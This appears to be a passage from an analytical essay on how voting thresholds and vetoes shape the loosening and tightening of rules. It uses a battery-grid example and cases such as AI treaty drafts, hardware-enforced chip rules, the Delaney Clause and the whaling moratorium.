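The main argument for a veto is that without one, some parties could relax a rule while another bears the risk. Suppose the hospital trust joined the battery agreement because of R3, the rule that hospitals always have power, and relied on it instead of buying more backup generators. If any two parties can change the rules, the grid operator and the consumer body could later exempt short faults from R3. Customers and the operator would save money, while the trust's patients would face the blackouts. A veto lets the trust keep the protection it joined for, even if the other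 parties' interests or leaders change.

A veto may also make agreement easier at the start. A trust that expects to be outvoted later might buy the generators anyway, or insist on a stricter rule than it needs so that the rule can be loosened and still protect it. The other parties may prefer giving it a veto to either of these.

### The two costs of a voting rule

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. They compared two costs to work out which rule a rational member would choose in advance.

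*External costs* are the harm a member expects from decisions others make against the member's interests. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must agree, because any member can then block a decision that would harm them.

*Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good bargains that never happen. As more members must agree, these costs rise slowly at first, because a proposer who meets an unreasonable demand can turn to someone else. They rise steeply close to unanimity, because each member's consent becomes indispensable and members can gain by holding out.

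If k is the number of members who must agree, the best rule for a member is the k that minimises

C(k) + D(k)

where C is the external cost and D the decision cost. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always want unanimity if decision costs were negligible.

The best k depends on the kind of decision. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want near-unanimity for decisions that alter rights they already hold, and a lower threshold for most public services. In their example, a zoning board may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours to change the permitted use of a plot of land.

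Loosening and tightening can differ in the same way. Here are invented costs for the hospital trust, external cost first and decision cost second.

| Parties who must agree | Cost to the trust if the change is a loosening | Cost to the trust if the change is a tightening |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60 + 1 = 61 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| Two | 30 + 4 = 34 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Three | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 + 20 = 20 |

The trust does best if loosening the specification requires all three parties to agree and tightening it requires two. The operator's figures might be reversed if tightening could force it to rebuild equipment, in which case it would want a veto over tightening. The calculation finds the rule that one party would choose, so the parties still have to decide whose losses matter more.

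### How thresholds affect mistakes

Suppose a board of five votes on proposed relaxations. Each member approves a harmful relaxation with probability 0.3 and a sound one with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. If a member approves with probability p, the chance that at least k of the five approve is

Σ C(5, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 5

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from five.

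| Votes needed | Harmful relaxations that pass | Sound relaxations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| Four | 3.1% | 52.8% |
| Five | 0.24% | 16.8% |

Unanimity blocks nearly every harmful relaxation, but also five out of six sound ones. The best threshold depends on the ratio of the harm a harmful relaxation does to the benefit of a sound one. If half of all proposals are sound, a simple majority is best when that ratio is between 0.4 and 2.3, four votes out of five when it is between 2.3 and 12.7, and unanimity when it is between 12.7 and 69. Above 69, even five approvals are too little evidence, and the board should refuse every relaxation.

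These figures assume that members vote for a relaxation whenever they think it is more likely to be sound than harmful, and do not already demand stronger evidence to account for the unequal losses.

The same reasoning supports a lower threshold for tightening. If a harmful relaxation does five times as much harm as a sound one does good, relaxing a restriction should need four votes, but imposing it should need only two. With these thresholds, the restriction applies whenever at least two members think it necessary, whether or not it was already in place. If tightening took three votes and exactly two members wanted the restriction, it would apply only if it was already in place.

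### Shared errors

The members will probably all read the same verifier's report, based on the same world model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose in 20% of cases every member follows the report, which is wrong as often as a single member would be. In the other 80%, they judge independently as before.

| Votes needed | Harmful relaxations that pass | Sound relaxations that pass |
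|---|---|---|
| Three | 19.0% | 81.0% |
| Four | 8.5% | 56.3% |
| Five | 6.2% | 27.4% |

Requiring unanimity now lets through about 25 times as many harmful relaxations as it did when errors were independent. Adding members would not help much, because at least 6% of harmful relaxations pass at any board size when everyone trusts the same faulty report. Giving one veto holder its own engineers and its own access to the battery data would help more.

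### Strategic voting

Members may also vote differently when the threshold changes. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that the others must then have found the evidence convincing, and vote to convict too. If all the jurors reason like this, their unanimity is weak evidence of guilt.

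Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that unanimity can then lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant can even rise as the jury gets larger. Many other voting rules, including a simple majority, produce fewer errors of both kinds.

The same thing can happen on the board of five if relaxations need unanimous approval. A member with doubts can change the outcome only when the other four approve. If half of all proposals are sound and the other four voted on their own judgement, the relaxation then has a 93% chance of being sound, even after allowing for that member's doubts. A member who considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad would therefore approve it.

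Once every member takes this into account, the board reaches an equilibrium in which nobody gains by voting differently and members with doubts approve 58% of the time. A unanimity rule then passes 17.8% of harmful relaxations and 51.2% of sound ones, so it does worse on both counts than a simple majority.

This happens only if the members are less worried about harm than the voting rule implies. If they think a harmful relaxation is 20 times as bad as a sound one is good, a 93% chance that the relaxation is sound is not enough, and members with doubts vote against it. The trust is likely to take this view of R3, since its own patients are at risk.

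Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) replied that real juries can discuss the case and can fail to reach a verdict, which may lead to a new trial. When either feature is added to the model, there are conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity outperforms every other rule. Parties to a specification can also talk before they vote and bring back a blocked proposal later. But discussion works well when everyone wants the right answer, and an operator that profits from looser rules has a reason to play down bad test results.

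### Supermajority rules for tax increases

Sixteen American states require a supermajority of legislators to raise taxes, which lets researchers study one-directional thresholds. Knight (2000), in *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, tried to measure the rule's effect on tax rates. Comparing states with and without the rule is misleading, because attitudes to tax affect both whether a state adopts the rule and how high its taxes are. Knight argued that states inclined towards higher taxes are more likely to adopt the rule, which makes it look less effective than it is.

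Knight corrected for this by first controlling for fixed differences between states. Knight then used the difficulty of amending each state's constitution, which affects whether a state adopts the rule, to separate the rule's effect from attitudes to tax. Knight concluded that supermajority rules had significantly reduced taxes.

CBPP's *State Supermajority Rules to Raise Revenues* reports that states with strict rules tax at nearly the same level as other states, and infers that the rules are unnecessary. That comparison does not refute Knight, because if the states with the rule would otherwise have had higher taxes, we would expect similar levels when the rule works.

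Lee (2019) found that supermajority rules reduced the tax burden in the short term, but that the effect disappeared after about 12 years. *Do States Circumvent Constitutional Supermajority Voting Requirements to Raise Taxes?* (2021) reports that both supporters and opponents suspect states of avoiding the rule, especially by raising fees, which it does not cover.

### Two draft treaties on superintelligence

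The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has helped to draft two versions of a treaty against the premature development of *artificial superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms people at every cognitive task. One, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Both limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model and set up an executive council and a technical body led by a director-general, but the two versions have different voting rules.

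| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Changing a limit on computation, up or down | Majority of council members voting | Both council members |
| Keeping an emergency change beyond 30 days | Majority of council members voting | Both council members |
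| Amending the main text | Every party | Both council members |

In the book's version, a third of the parties must support an amendment before anyone formally considers it, and all of them must then accept it. *Treaty Revision Process* also provides a quicker route, under which an amendment that the council recommends passes if no party rejects it within 90 days. According to the commentary, the strict procedure is meant to resist short-term pressure to relax the treaty's limits.

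The unanimity rule does not protect the numerical limits, though. The director-general can propose a higher limit, and the council can approve it by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six states could be enough to approve it. The unanimity rule mainly protects the treaty's purposes and voting procedures, and it obstructs improving them as much as weakening them.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and give the United States and China each a veto over raising that limit. They present this as a defence against pressure to relax the limit, but either country could also veto lowering it. Other parties could recommend amendments but not veto them.

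An equal veto favours loosening here because a fixed limit on training computation protects less over time. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable. If algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit models that would have needed 8 × 10²⁴ at the start. A country that wanted more powerful AI would only have to veto every reduction in the limit.

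The director-general can act at once if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. By contrast, the technical body can authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology unless a council member vetoes them. On this point, the draft makes loosening easier than tightening.

One of its rules does work as a veto only over permission. Each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

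Scher and colleagues defend obstacles to tightening by arguing that overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. This concern is reasonable, but they could address it without giving each country a permanent veto. For example, an emergency reduction could stay in force for a year unless both countries voted to end it.

### Vetoes built into AI chips

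Governments might also enforce a veto through hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, proposes fitting AI chips with a secure processor that enforces rules about how people may use the chips. In the basic design, the rules change as follows.

1. During assembly, the manufacturer loads each chip with the public keys of a few *approvers*, probably major states or groups of states.
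2. The chip accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them, so each approver has a veto.
3. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, for example three months, which a clock on the chip measures.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones. Otherwise the chip locks.

A veto over every change protects approvers from rules aimed at them, such as a limit on a type of chip that only one country uses. But it also makes the specification harder to tighten. Aarne and Petrie point out that the most risk-tolerant approver determines how much risk the whole system accepts, because no new restriction can pass without that approver's consent.

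Because a majority can extend the rules, no single approver can hold the others to ransom by letting every chip lock. Such a threat would be especially dangerous if that approver had secretly found a way to free its own chips. But if a single approver could extend the rules, it could agree to stricter ones and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, though with only three approvers, two could still collude against the third.

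Aarne and Petrie also consider dropping the extension and letting any approver stop AI development by refusing to sign. A refusal would then remove existing permissions, whereas in the basic design it usually leaves the old rules in place. Whether a veto restrains tightening or loosening therefore depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree.

The chips could make such a refusal less drastic by falling back on a stricter *baseline ruleset* when approval lapses. It would always allow small computations, and might allow people to run existing models but not to do research on more advanced ones. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into the first versions of the technology.

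The battery parties could use the same idea without special hardware. They might lower the floor to 10% for one year, after which it would return to 20% unless all three parties renewed the change. They would first have to check that the controller can meet all the rules with a 20% floor, which it could not do with a 30% floor.

Aarne and Petrie call a rule a "ratchet" if it allows restrictions on chips to be loosened but never tightened. The direction of a ratchet depends on whom its designers want to protect, and this one protects chip owners from abusive new rules. Designers could achieve it simply by making updates optional, but then nobody could add a restriction when a new danger appeared or force owners to fix a security flaw.

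### The ban on mining in Antarctica

The Antarctic mining ban shows how parties can make a rule harder to remove without relying on votes alone. The 1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, which took effect in 1998, bans all mineral activities except scientific research. The treaty's consultative parties, the states with voting rights, can amend the protocol at any time if they all agree.

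From 2048, any consultative party can also call a review conference. The ban does not expire then, as people sometimes suppose, but the conference can begin to remove it. Three conditions apply:

1. A majority of the parties must adopt the change, including three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991.
2. Three quarters of the consultative parties must ratify it, including all 26 of those states.
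3. A binding legal regime must be in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms.

Each of the 26 states therefore keeps a veto, but the voting requirements also apply to conference amendments that make the protocol stricter. Only the third condition is specific to mining. It prevents states from removing the ban first and arguing about environmental rules afterwards.

The protocol also lets states escape a deadlock. If a change adopted by the conference has not taken effect within three years, any party can give notice to withdraw, and leaves two years later. This reduces the power of a state that refuses to ratify, because others may leave and then mine without the protocol's protections.

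The battery parties could attach a similar condition to R3, so that no exemption takes effect until the hospitals have another guaranteed supply and the verifier has checked it. The trust would then have some protection even if it lost a vote.

### Who should hold the veto

The parties could give a veto over loosening a rule to everyone, to the party the rule protects, or to an independent body. Giving it to everyone is simple and avoids arguments about who is at risk, but each extra veto holder blocks more changes that would have been sound.

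Suppose the trust understands hospital power better than the other two parties. It approves 10% of harmful exemptions from R3 and 90% of sound ones, while the operator and the consumer body still approve 30% and 70%. If all three judge independently, the results are:

| Who must agree | Harmful exemptions that pass | Sound exemptions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any two parties | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| The trust and at least one other | 5.1% | 81.9% |
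| All three | 0.9% | 44.1% |

Giving only the trust a veto blocks more than half of the harmful exemptions that would otherwise pass, and lowers the share of sound exemptions that pass by about five percentage points. Giving everyone a veto blocks even more harmful exemptions, but also blocks most of the sound ones.

This depends on whether the trust judges proposals fairly. It bears the risk but receives little of the benefit, so it may refuse exemptions that are good for the region as a whole. If it approved only 40% of the sound exemptions, 36.4% would pass.

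*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also supports giving vetoes to the people most exposed to harm, here over military uses of AI research. It argues that these communities know things about how systems cause harm that outside experts miss, and that consulting them without giving them the power to block a project is too weak. On bodies overseeing surveillance technology, representatives of the people under surveillance would have the same power as technical experts.

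Sahoo and colleagues' argument about knowledge is stronger than the model they offer in support. The model compares research governance with and without a veto, but it assumes that a veto is fully enforceable, so it cannot show how well vetoes would work in practice. They call for studies of real veto decisions.

A veto for the protected party suits R3 because the trust runs the hospitals. It suits R2 less well because unstable frequency can affect everyone on the grid and no single party represents them all. An independent safety regulator would be a better holder of the veto for R2. It would not profit from a looser rule, but it might know less than the operator, and the operator might gain influence over it. Even for R3, the trust may not represent patients at a private clinic, so the parties would have to decide whether the clinic needs its own representative.

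### Hold-outs and concentrated power

A party with a veto can demand payment for its consent, which is sometimes desirable. If a lower floor saves £5 million a year and costs the trust £1 million in extra risk, the operator could pay the trust £2 million for new generators and both would be better off. But if the consumer body also has a veto, and it and the trust each demand £3 million, their demands exceed the saving and a useful change fails. Buchanan and Tullock predicted this kind of bargaining when decisions require near-unanimous consent.

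A partial threshold removes most of that power. If members of the board of five vote on their own judgement, requiring four votes instead of five raises the share of sound relaxations that pass from 16.8% to 52.8%. It also prevents any single member from holding out for a larger payment. But four members can then outvote the one who bears the risk.

Parties can reduce that danger by requiring agreement from particular groups as well as a total number of votes. *lit review of some international organisations* cites Zamora (1980) on *concurrent majorities*, where a proposal must win a majority in each of several blocs. The Montreal Protocol requires separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. A similar rule for R3 could require majorities of both the board and the hospitals on the grid, so no single hospital could block a change that most hospitals accepted.

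When one party holds a veto, the others can limit the grounds for using it. Sahoo and colleagues propose allowing vetoes only when a case meets thresholds set in advance. Their proposal also includes a collective decision, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. They accept that hostile interests could still capture a veto body.

For R3, the trust might have 60 days to object to an exemption and would have to name the hospitals at risk and present its evidence. It could refuse because the batteries had failed a winter test, but not because it wanted cheaper electricity. A panel could overturn on appeal a refusal unrelated to hospital power. If the trust missed the deadline, the parties should ask the panel to decide, since treating silence as consent would let a dangerous exemption pass because the trust overlooked it.

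The panel's powers need limits too. If it could overrule the trust whenever it disagreed about the risk, it would in effect hold the veto, and the operator would lobby the panel instead. But if it could review only whether the trust's reasons were relevant, an overcautious trust could still keep a mistaken restriction in place for years. Letting the panel order an independent test would be a reasonable compromise, because the panel could then challenge the trust's evidence without deciding how much risk the hospitals should bear.

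## How mistaken restrictions persist and how corrections can get through

A veto over loosening restrictions protects mistaken restrictions as firmly as sound ones. It can also stop parties from adopting a restriction they need temporarily, or from fixing one that has gone wrong.

### Losing the ability to undo a restriction

A common argument for making tightening easy, that the parties can always lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, holds only if lifting it is easy too.

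Suppose a restriction is worth £4 million in total if the grid needs it and costs £1 million a year if it doesn't. Each year, each of the three parties has an independent 50% chance of recognising that an unneeded restriction should go. If any two parties can lift it, the mistake lasts two years on average and costs £2 million. If all three must agree, it lasts eight years and costs £8 million. Let q be the chance that the grid needs the restriction. The parties should adopt it when

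4q > 2(1 − q), or q > 33%, if two parties can lift it

4q > 8(1 − q), or q > 67%, if all three must agree

A veto over loosening restrictions therefore weakens the case for making them easy to add, so parties who adopt such a veto should ask for better evidence before they add a restriction.

Evidence against a restriction can also be hard to collect while it is in force. If the floor is 30%, the batteries never run at 25%, so the grid operator learns nothing about how they would perform there. The hospital trust can truthfully keep saying that nobody has shown a lower floor to be safe.

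### Refusing a restriction that everyone would accept for a while

Suppose engineers suspect that some battery cells have a fault that appears only at low charge. All three parties would like a floor of 25% until the engineers have checked the cells. The hospitals would be safe, because full batteries could still deliver 75 MWh and the longest blackout requires 72 MWh.

The operator and the consumer body may vote against the change anyway, because the trust could later refuse to go back to 20%. Suppose the higher floor saves each of them £1 million this winter and costs each of them £0.4 million a year afterwards. If they see a 50% chance that the trust will keep it for ten years, the expected later cost is £2 million each, so each would expect to lose £1 million overall by agreeing. The trust then can't get a second vote, so the batteries run through the winter with a suspected fault.

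Dziuda and Loeper (2016) analysed this kind of refusal in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. In their model, the parties vote repeatedly as conditions change, and their last agreement stays in force until they reach a new one. Economists call this an *endogenous status quo* because the parties' own decisions determine the default.

In the basic version there are two parties and two options, which could be a restriction and no restriction. In each period a party gains θ if the restriction is in force and loses θ if it isn't. θ changes from period to period and can be negative. Changing the default takes both votes. A party that cared only about the present would vote for the restriction whenever θ > 0. A party that looks ahead votes for it when θ > c, where

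c = (δ/2) × (V(no restriction) − V(restriction))

V is how much that party values starting the next period with a given default, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the future.

The default matters only when the parties disagree, so each party considers which default it would want then. A party that likes the restriction on average, but less than the other party does, will want "no restriction" as the default. It therefore votes against the restriction even in some periods when it would benefit from it.

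An earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), gives a numerical example in which both parties favour the restriction on average, one strongly (average θ of 1) and the other barely (0.01). The same random shocks affect both, and δ is 0.95. Their interests conflict in 34% of periods, but they vote differently in 77%. The lukewarm party supports the restriction only when its benefit exceeds about 0.8, and the keen party agrees to lift it only when its harm exceeds about 1.25. Each party's stubbornness makes disagreement more likely, which makes the default more important and gives both parties a reason to be more stubborn. The 2016 paper shows that very patient parties can stop agreeing altogether, even if their preferences are almost the same.

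Unequal voting rules can make this worse. In another example from the 2011 version, two of three members can impose a restriction, but all three must agree to lift it. The middle member dislikes the restriction on average, and its strongest supporter likes it mildly.

| Voting rule and behaviour | Share of time the restriction is in force, in the long run |
|---|---|
| Two votes in both directions | 31% |
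| Two votes to impose, three to lift, and members consider only the present | 45% |
| Two votes to impose, three to lift, and members look ahead | 0.04% |

The unequal rule was supposed to favour the restriction, but in the very long run, members who look ahead almost never adopt it. With the same numbers, though, a restriction already in force would survive for more than 700 periods on average, so the rule mostly preserves whatever the members start with. Anyone who wants strict rules under such a procedure should try to get them into the first version of the specification.

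The model leaves out payments between the parties and compromises between the two options, either of which could make an agreement possible. The problem also disappears if a simple majority decides in both directions, because the member in the middle can then reverse any decision later. Dziuda and Loeper suggest that rules in the US Congress may have the perverse effect. A simple majority can pass measures that cut the budget deficit, but some measures that raise it need 60% of the vote. Legislators who would otherwise accept restraint in a boom may refuse it because they might then be unable to spend more in a recession. Dziuda and Loeper offer this as an illustration and do not test it.

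Parties who fear a permanent restriction may choose a worse one because it will be easier to remove. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019), in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, extended the model to include a measure that is worse for everyone than the obvious alternative. Supporters of the worse measure will be more willing to repeal it when conditions improve, so opponents are more willing to accept it now. This happens when the parties differ moderately, since parties who nearly agree don't need the worse measure and parties who are far apart would not repeal it either. The paper gives the example of American conservatives who resisted a carbon tax, which one of them had called a "one-way door", although most economists prefer such a tax to detailed regulation of power plants.

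On the grid, the operator might refuse a 25% floor but agree to run expensive diesel generators every night until the engineers have checked the cells. Nobody would want to keep the generators running afterwards. All the parties would have preferred a temporary higher floor if they could have trusted that it would end, but the generators are still better than no protection.

### Repairs that have to loosen something

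Suppose the trust and the consumer body voted to raise the floor to 30% before anyone noticed that this would conflict with R3, which requires the batteries to supply the hospitals through a 12-hour blackout. With a 30% floor, even full batteries would fall 2 MWh short.

The engineers propose lowering the floor to 20% during blackouts and requiring the controller to hold at least 92 MWh whenever forecasters expect a storm. This is a mixed change, because the first part permits deeper discharge and the second adds a restriction. The trust now supports the repair, but loosening needs the votes of all three parties, and the consumer body objects that deep discharges wear out the batteries and will raise bills. It asks the operator for a rebate in return for its vote.

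Splitting the change does not help. The parties could adopt the storm rule immediately through the easier procedure, but the floor and R3 would still conflict in the last 20 minutes of the longest blackout.

The consumer body's veto doesn't preserve the 30% floor in that blackout either. Once the charge falls to 30%, the controller must either breach the floor or cut off the hospitals. Because the parties haven't decided which, the programmers who wrote the controller will have decided for them, perhaps without realising it. When the verifier shows that rules conflict, the parties should not treat refusing to relax any of them as the cautious choice.

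### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred regulators from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Congress can change the clause like any other statute, and needs the same votes to strengthen it as to weaken it. Regulators, however, could only apply it, even when the risk was tiny.

The clause caused the most trouble with pesticides. The National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* explains that the law treated residues in processed food as additives but judged residues on raw crops by weighing risks against benefits. According to Mintzer and Osteen (1997), in *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food*, a processed food could not contain more residue of a possible carcinogen than was allowed on the raw crop. A legal residue on a tomato could therefore become illegal when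 a factory concentrated the tomato into paste.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to correct this in 1988 by exempting pesticides whose cancer risk was insignificant. In 1992 a federal appeals court overturned the exemption because it contradicted the plain words of the clause. Several attempts at reform failed in Congress before the Food Quality Protection Act passed in 1996, by 417 votes to none in the House and by unanimous consent in the Senate.

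The new law removed pesticide residues from the clause and applied one standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm", to both raw and processed food. EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* lists restrictions the law also imposed: the agency now had to count exposure from drinking water and other sources outside work, consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way, and make special provision for infants and children.

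Opinions about the clause differed. The American Council on Science and Health (2012), an advocacy group, called it a scientifically indefensible double standard that focused on hypothetical risks and kept known hazards on the market when lesser hazards could have replaced them. Byrd (1997), in *Goodbye Pesticides?*, described three camps in the pesticide debate: farming interests who considered pesticides essential, moderates who wanted tight restrictions without bans, and environmentalists who wanted to eliminate pesticides. Environmental Working Group's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* compared the 1996 standard favourably with an industry bill that would have repealed the clause, adopted an undefined "negligible risk" standard and made the EPA weigh health against economic benefits.

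For pesticides, the restriction was a mistake by almost anyone's standards. Neither someone who wants no cancer risk nor someone who accepts small risks has a reason to ban a residue in tomato paste but allow it on tomatoes. The clause still applies to other additives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, but whether it is a mistake there is disputed. An absolute ban leaves officials no discretion for companies to influence, but it can also forbid harmless things. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration withdrew approval for the dye Red No. 3 under a matching clause for colourings because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

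Procedure and politics each kept the mistake in place for part of the time. The EPA's correction failed in 1992 because of the clause's wording. Congress could have acted with an ordinary majority, but political disagreement delayed it. The American Council on Science and Health blamed interest groups and bureaucratic constituencies for obstructing full repeal. The court's ruling probably helped reform by ending the EPA's workaround, since farmers then faced losing pesticides they were using.

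The 1996 law relaxed the rule on processed food and also tightened the rules on children's exposure, so each camp could vote for something it wanted. Requiring a separate vote on every relaxation might have blocked the law.

### The whaling moratorium

On 23 July 1982, the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, for a moratorium on commercial whaling. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, all eight countries with whaling industries objected strongly.

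Article III of the 1946 whaling treaty (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946) requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting to change a catch limit, whether to raise it or lower it. In 1982 the moratorium's supporters won 25 votes, one more than they needed, after the Commission had rejected more than 20 similar proposals over the previous decade.

The members adopted the moratorium on commercial whaling as a pause. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* sets all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". It requires the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. It does not specify what happens if the members fail to agree on new limits, so the limits stay at zero.

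The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the whaling moratorium. Scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers for members to agree on catch limits, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The Commission made progress on the first problem in 1994 by endorsing a cautious method of calculating catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure, but its *History and Purpose* records that the Commission had yet to implement the procedure.

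Whaling countries argue that the moratorium was meant to manage whale stocks, and that its text requires members to consider new limits in light of the science. Many opponents think that whales deserve protection even when they are abundant, or do not trust whalers to keep to a limit. *International Whaling Commission*, a page by the US agency NOAA Fisheries, attributes the ban to overexploitation.

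The original pause was reasonable, given how little the members knew and how much earlier whaling had depleted the stocks. The dispute over whether to continue it is about values as well as facts. Scientific uncertainty became a weaker defense of a zero limit on every stock once the Commission had a method designed to allow for that uncertainty. The limit is not a mistake if it expresses the view that people should not hunt whales commercially, but the members never agreed to adopt it for that reason.

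Particular votes make it easier to tell what preserved the ban. Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that in June 2006 members passed a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary" by 33 votes to 32. Lifting it would have required three-quarters of the votes, or 49 of those 65. If the same members had voted the same way on actual catch limits, the three-quarters rule would have kept the ban in place, though some may have been more willing to support a resolution without legal force than a return to whaling.

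In 2018 Japan proposed letting a simple majority change quotas. Animal Welfare Institute's *2018* (2018) opposed the proposal as a step towards commercial whaling. Members rejected Japan's package by 41 votes to 27. By then a majority opposed the change, and that opposition alone would have kept the ban.

Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the Commission, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019. It also stopped whaling in the Southern Hemisphere, where it had been hunting under an exemption for scientific research. Norway and Iceland were already whaling under formal objections, which exempt them from the ban. The three-quarters rule kept the ban in place but could not make the countries that the ban was meant to restrain accept it.

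The whaling nations would probably have voted against even a pause that was certain to end, so this case does not show that fear of a permanent ban made countries refuse a temporary one. But anyone who now proposes a "pause" in another treaty will have to explain how it would end, because negotiators can point to the whaling case.

### Provisional tightening

One remedy is to make new restrictions temporary unless more of the parties confirm them. Any two parties could raise the charge floor for six months, after which it would return to 20% unless all three agreed to keep the higher floor. The operator could then accept a 25% floor while engineers check the cells, since the trust could not extend it alone.

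Dziuda and Loeper's model supports this approach. If the default is fixed in advance, today's vote does not affect tomorrow's bargaining position, so the parties vote according to their present interests. In a still earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) found that a fixed default usually serves the parties better overall than one that follows their last decision. They added in the 2011 version that a fixed default can do worse if conditions tend to persist and call for different rules at different times, because the parties have to renew a suitable rule repeatedly. In the example they calculated, the disadvantage was small.

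The U.S. Congress' *Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* (1996) contains a provision of this kind. It lets the EPA issue an emergency order against a pesticide before starting the full procedure for cancelling its registration or changing its classification. The order expires unless the agency starts that procedure within 90 days. The agency can therefore act quickly, but it cannot use an emergency order to avoid justifying its decision.

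Automatic expiry gives power to whoever benefits from delay. If the engineers find that the fault is real, the operator can still end the higher floor by refusing to confirm it. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues for a general presumption against temporary laws because interest groups can extract more from legislators each time a law comes up for renewal, and because people find it hard to plan around a law that may lapse. Kysar also doubts that expiry dates give legislators better information. The presumption is weaker for emergencies and experiments, so it applies less to the suspected fault than to a settled rule like R3.

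The parties would also have to limit renewals. If two of them could adopt the same temporary floor every six months, they could make it permanent without the third party's consent. They could require new evidence for a second term and unanimity for a third. If the test results support the higher floor but the operator refuses to confirm it, an independent panel could extend it.

A time limit does not prevent harm before a restriction expires. A provisional floor of 30% would endanger the hospitals for six months, so the verifier should check that the rules are still compatible before any restriction takes effect, even a temporary one.

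### The smallest relaxation that works

The parties could agree in advance that if the rules conflict, they will allow the smallest relaxation that removes the conflict. A solver would calculate that relaxation, which would leave less to bargain over.

Researchers have developed methods for weakening requirements in systems such as drones and robots. They write the requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "the charge stays above 30% for the next 12 hours". *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) extends this language so that designers can set how far each number and time limit may move. It also measures how far a requirement has moved, so that the system can weaken it no more than necessary. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*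 (2024) adds a way for the system to strengthen a temporarily weakened requirement again, as far as conditions allow.

For the charge floor, the calculation is simple. With a floor of f%, full batteries of 100 MWh can deliver 100 − f MWh, so the hospitals get their 72 MWh if

100 − f ≥ 72, or f ≤ 28

The smallest reduction that resolves the conflict is therefore from 30% to 28%. But the parties could instead let the hospitals lose power for the last 20 minutes of a 12-hour blackout, or cut their supply from 6 MW to about 5.8 MW throughout. Two percentage points of charge, 20 minutes and 0.2 MW have no common unit, so someone has to decide which relaxation is smallest.

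A solver with a poorly chosen measure might sacrifice the hospitals. The method in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) minimises the total relaxation of time limits across a robot's tasks and can remove a task entirely if necessary. Removing a task may be sensible for a delivery robot, but the parties would not want the solver to drop a hospital. They should set the permitted relaxation of R3 at zero and let the solver change only R1, to no lower than 20%.

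The smallest relaxation may also leave no spare capacity. With a 28% floor, the batteries must be full whenever a blackout could begin, so the controller couldn't use them to supply the evening peak or steady the grid's frequency. If the batteries lost 3% of their capacity, they could deliver only about 70 MWh and the conflict would return. A 20% floor during blackouts is a larger relaxation but a better repair. The parties should therefore ask for the smallest relaxation that leaves a stated safety margin, and have the verifier check it against all three rules.

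Agreeing on the limits in advance weakens the veto in a way the trust can accept, because the trust has already consented to any floor between 20% and 30% that resolves a conflict and keeps its veto over everything else. But the parties can agree on such limits only for conflicts they foresee.

### Emergency relaxations that end automatically

When the parties cannot wait for a vote, emergency rules let someone relax a restriction at once, provided the change expires automatically. Underhill and Ayres (2022) describe how American governments responded to COVID-19 with waivers, exemptions and emergency powers, most of which were due to expire and restore the earlier law.

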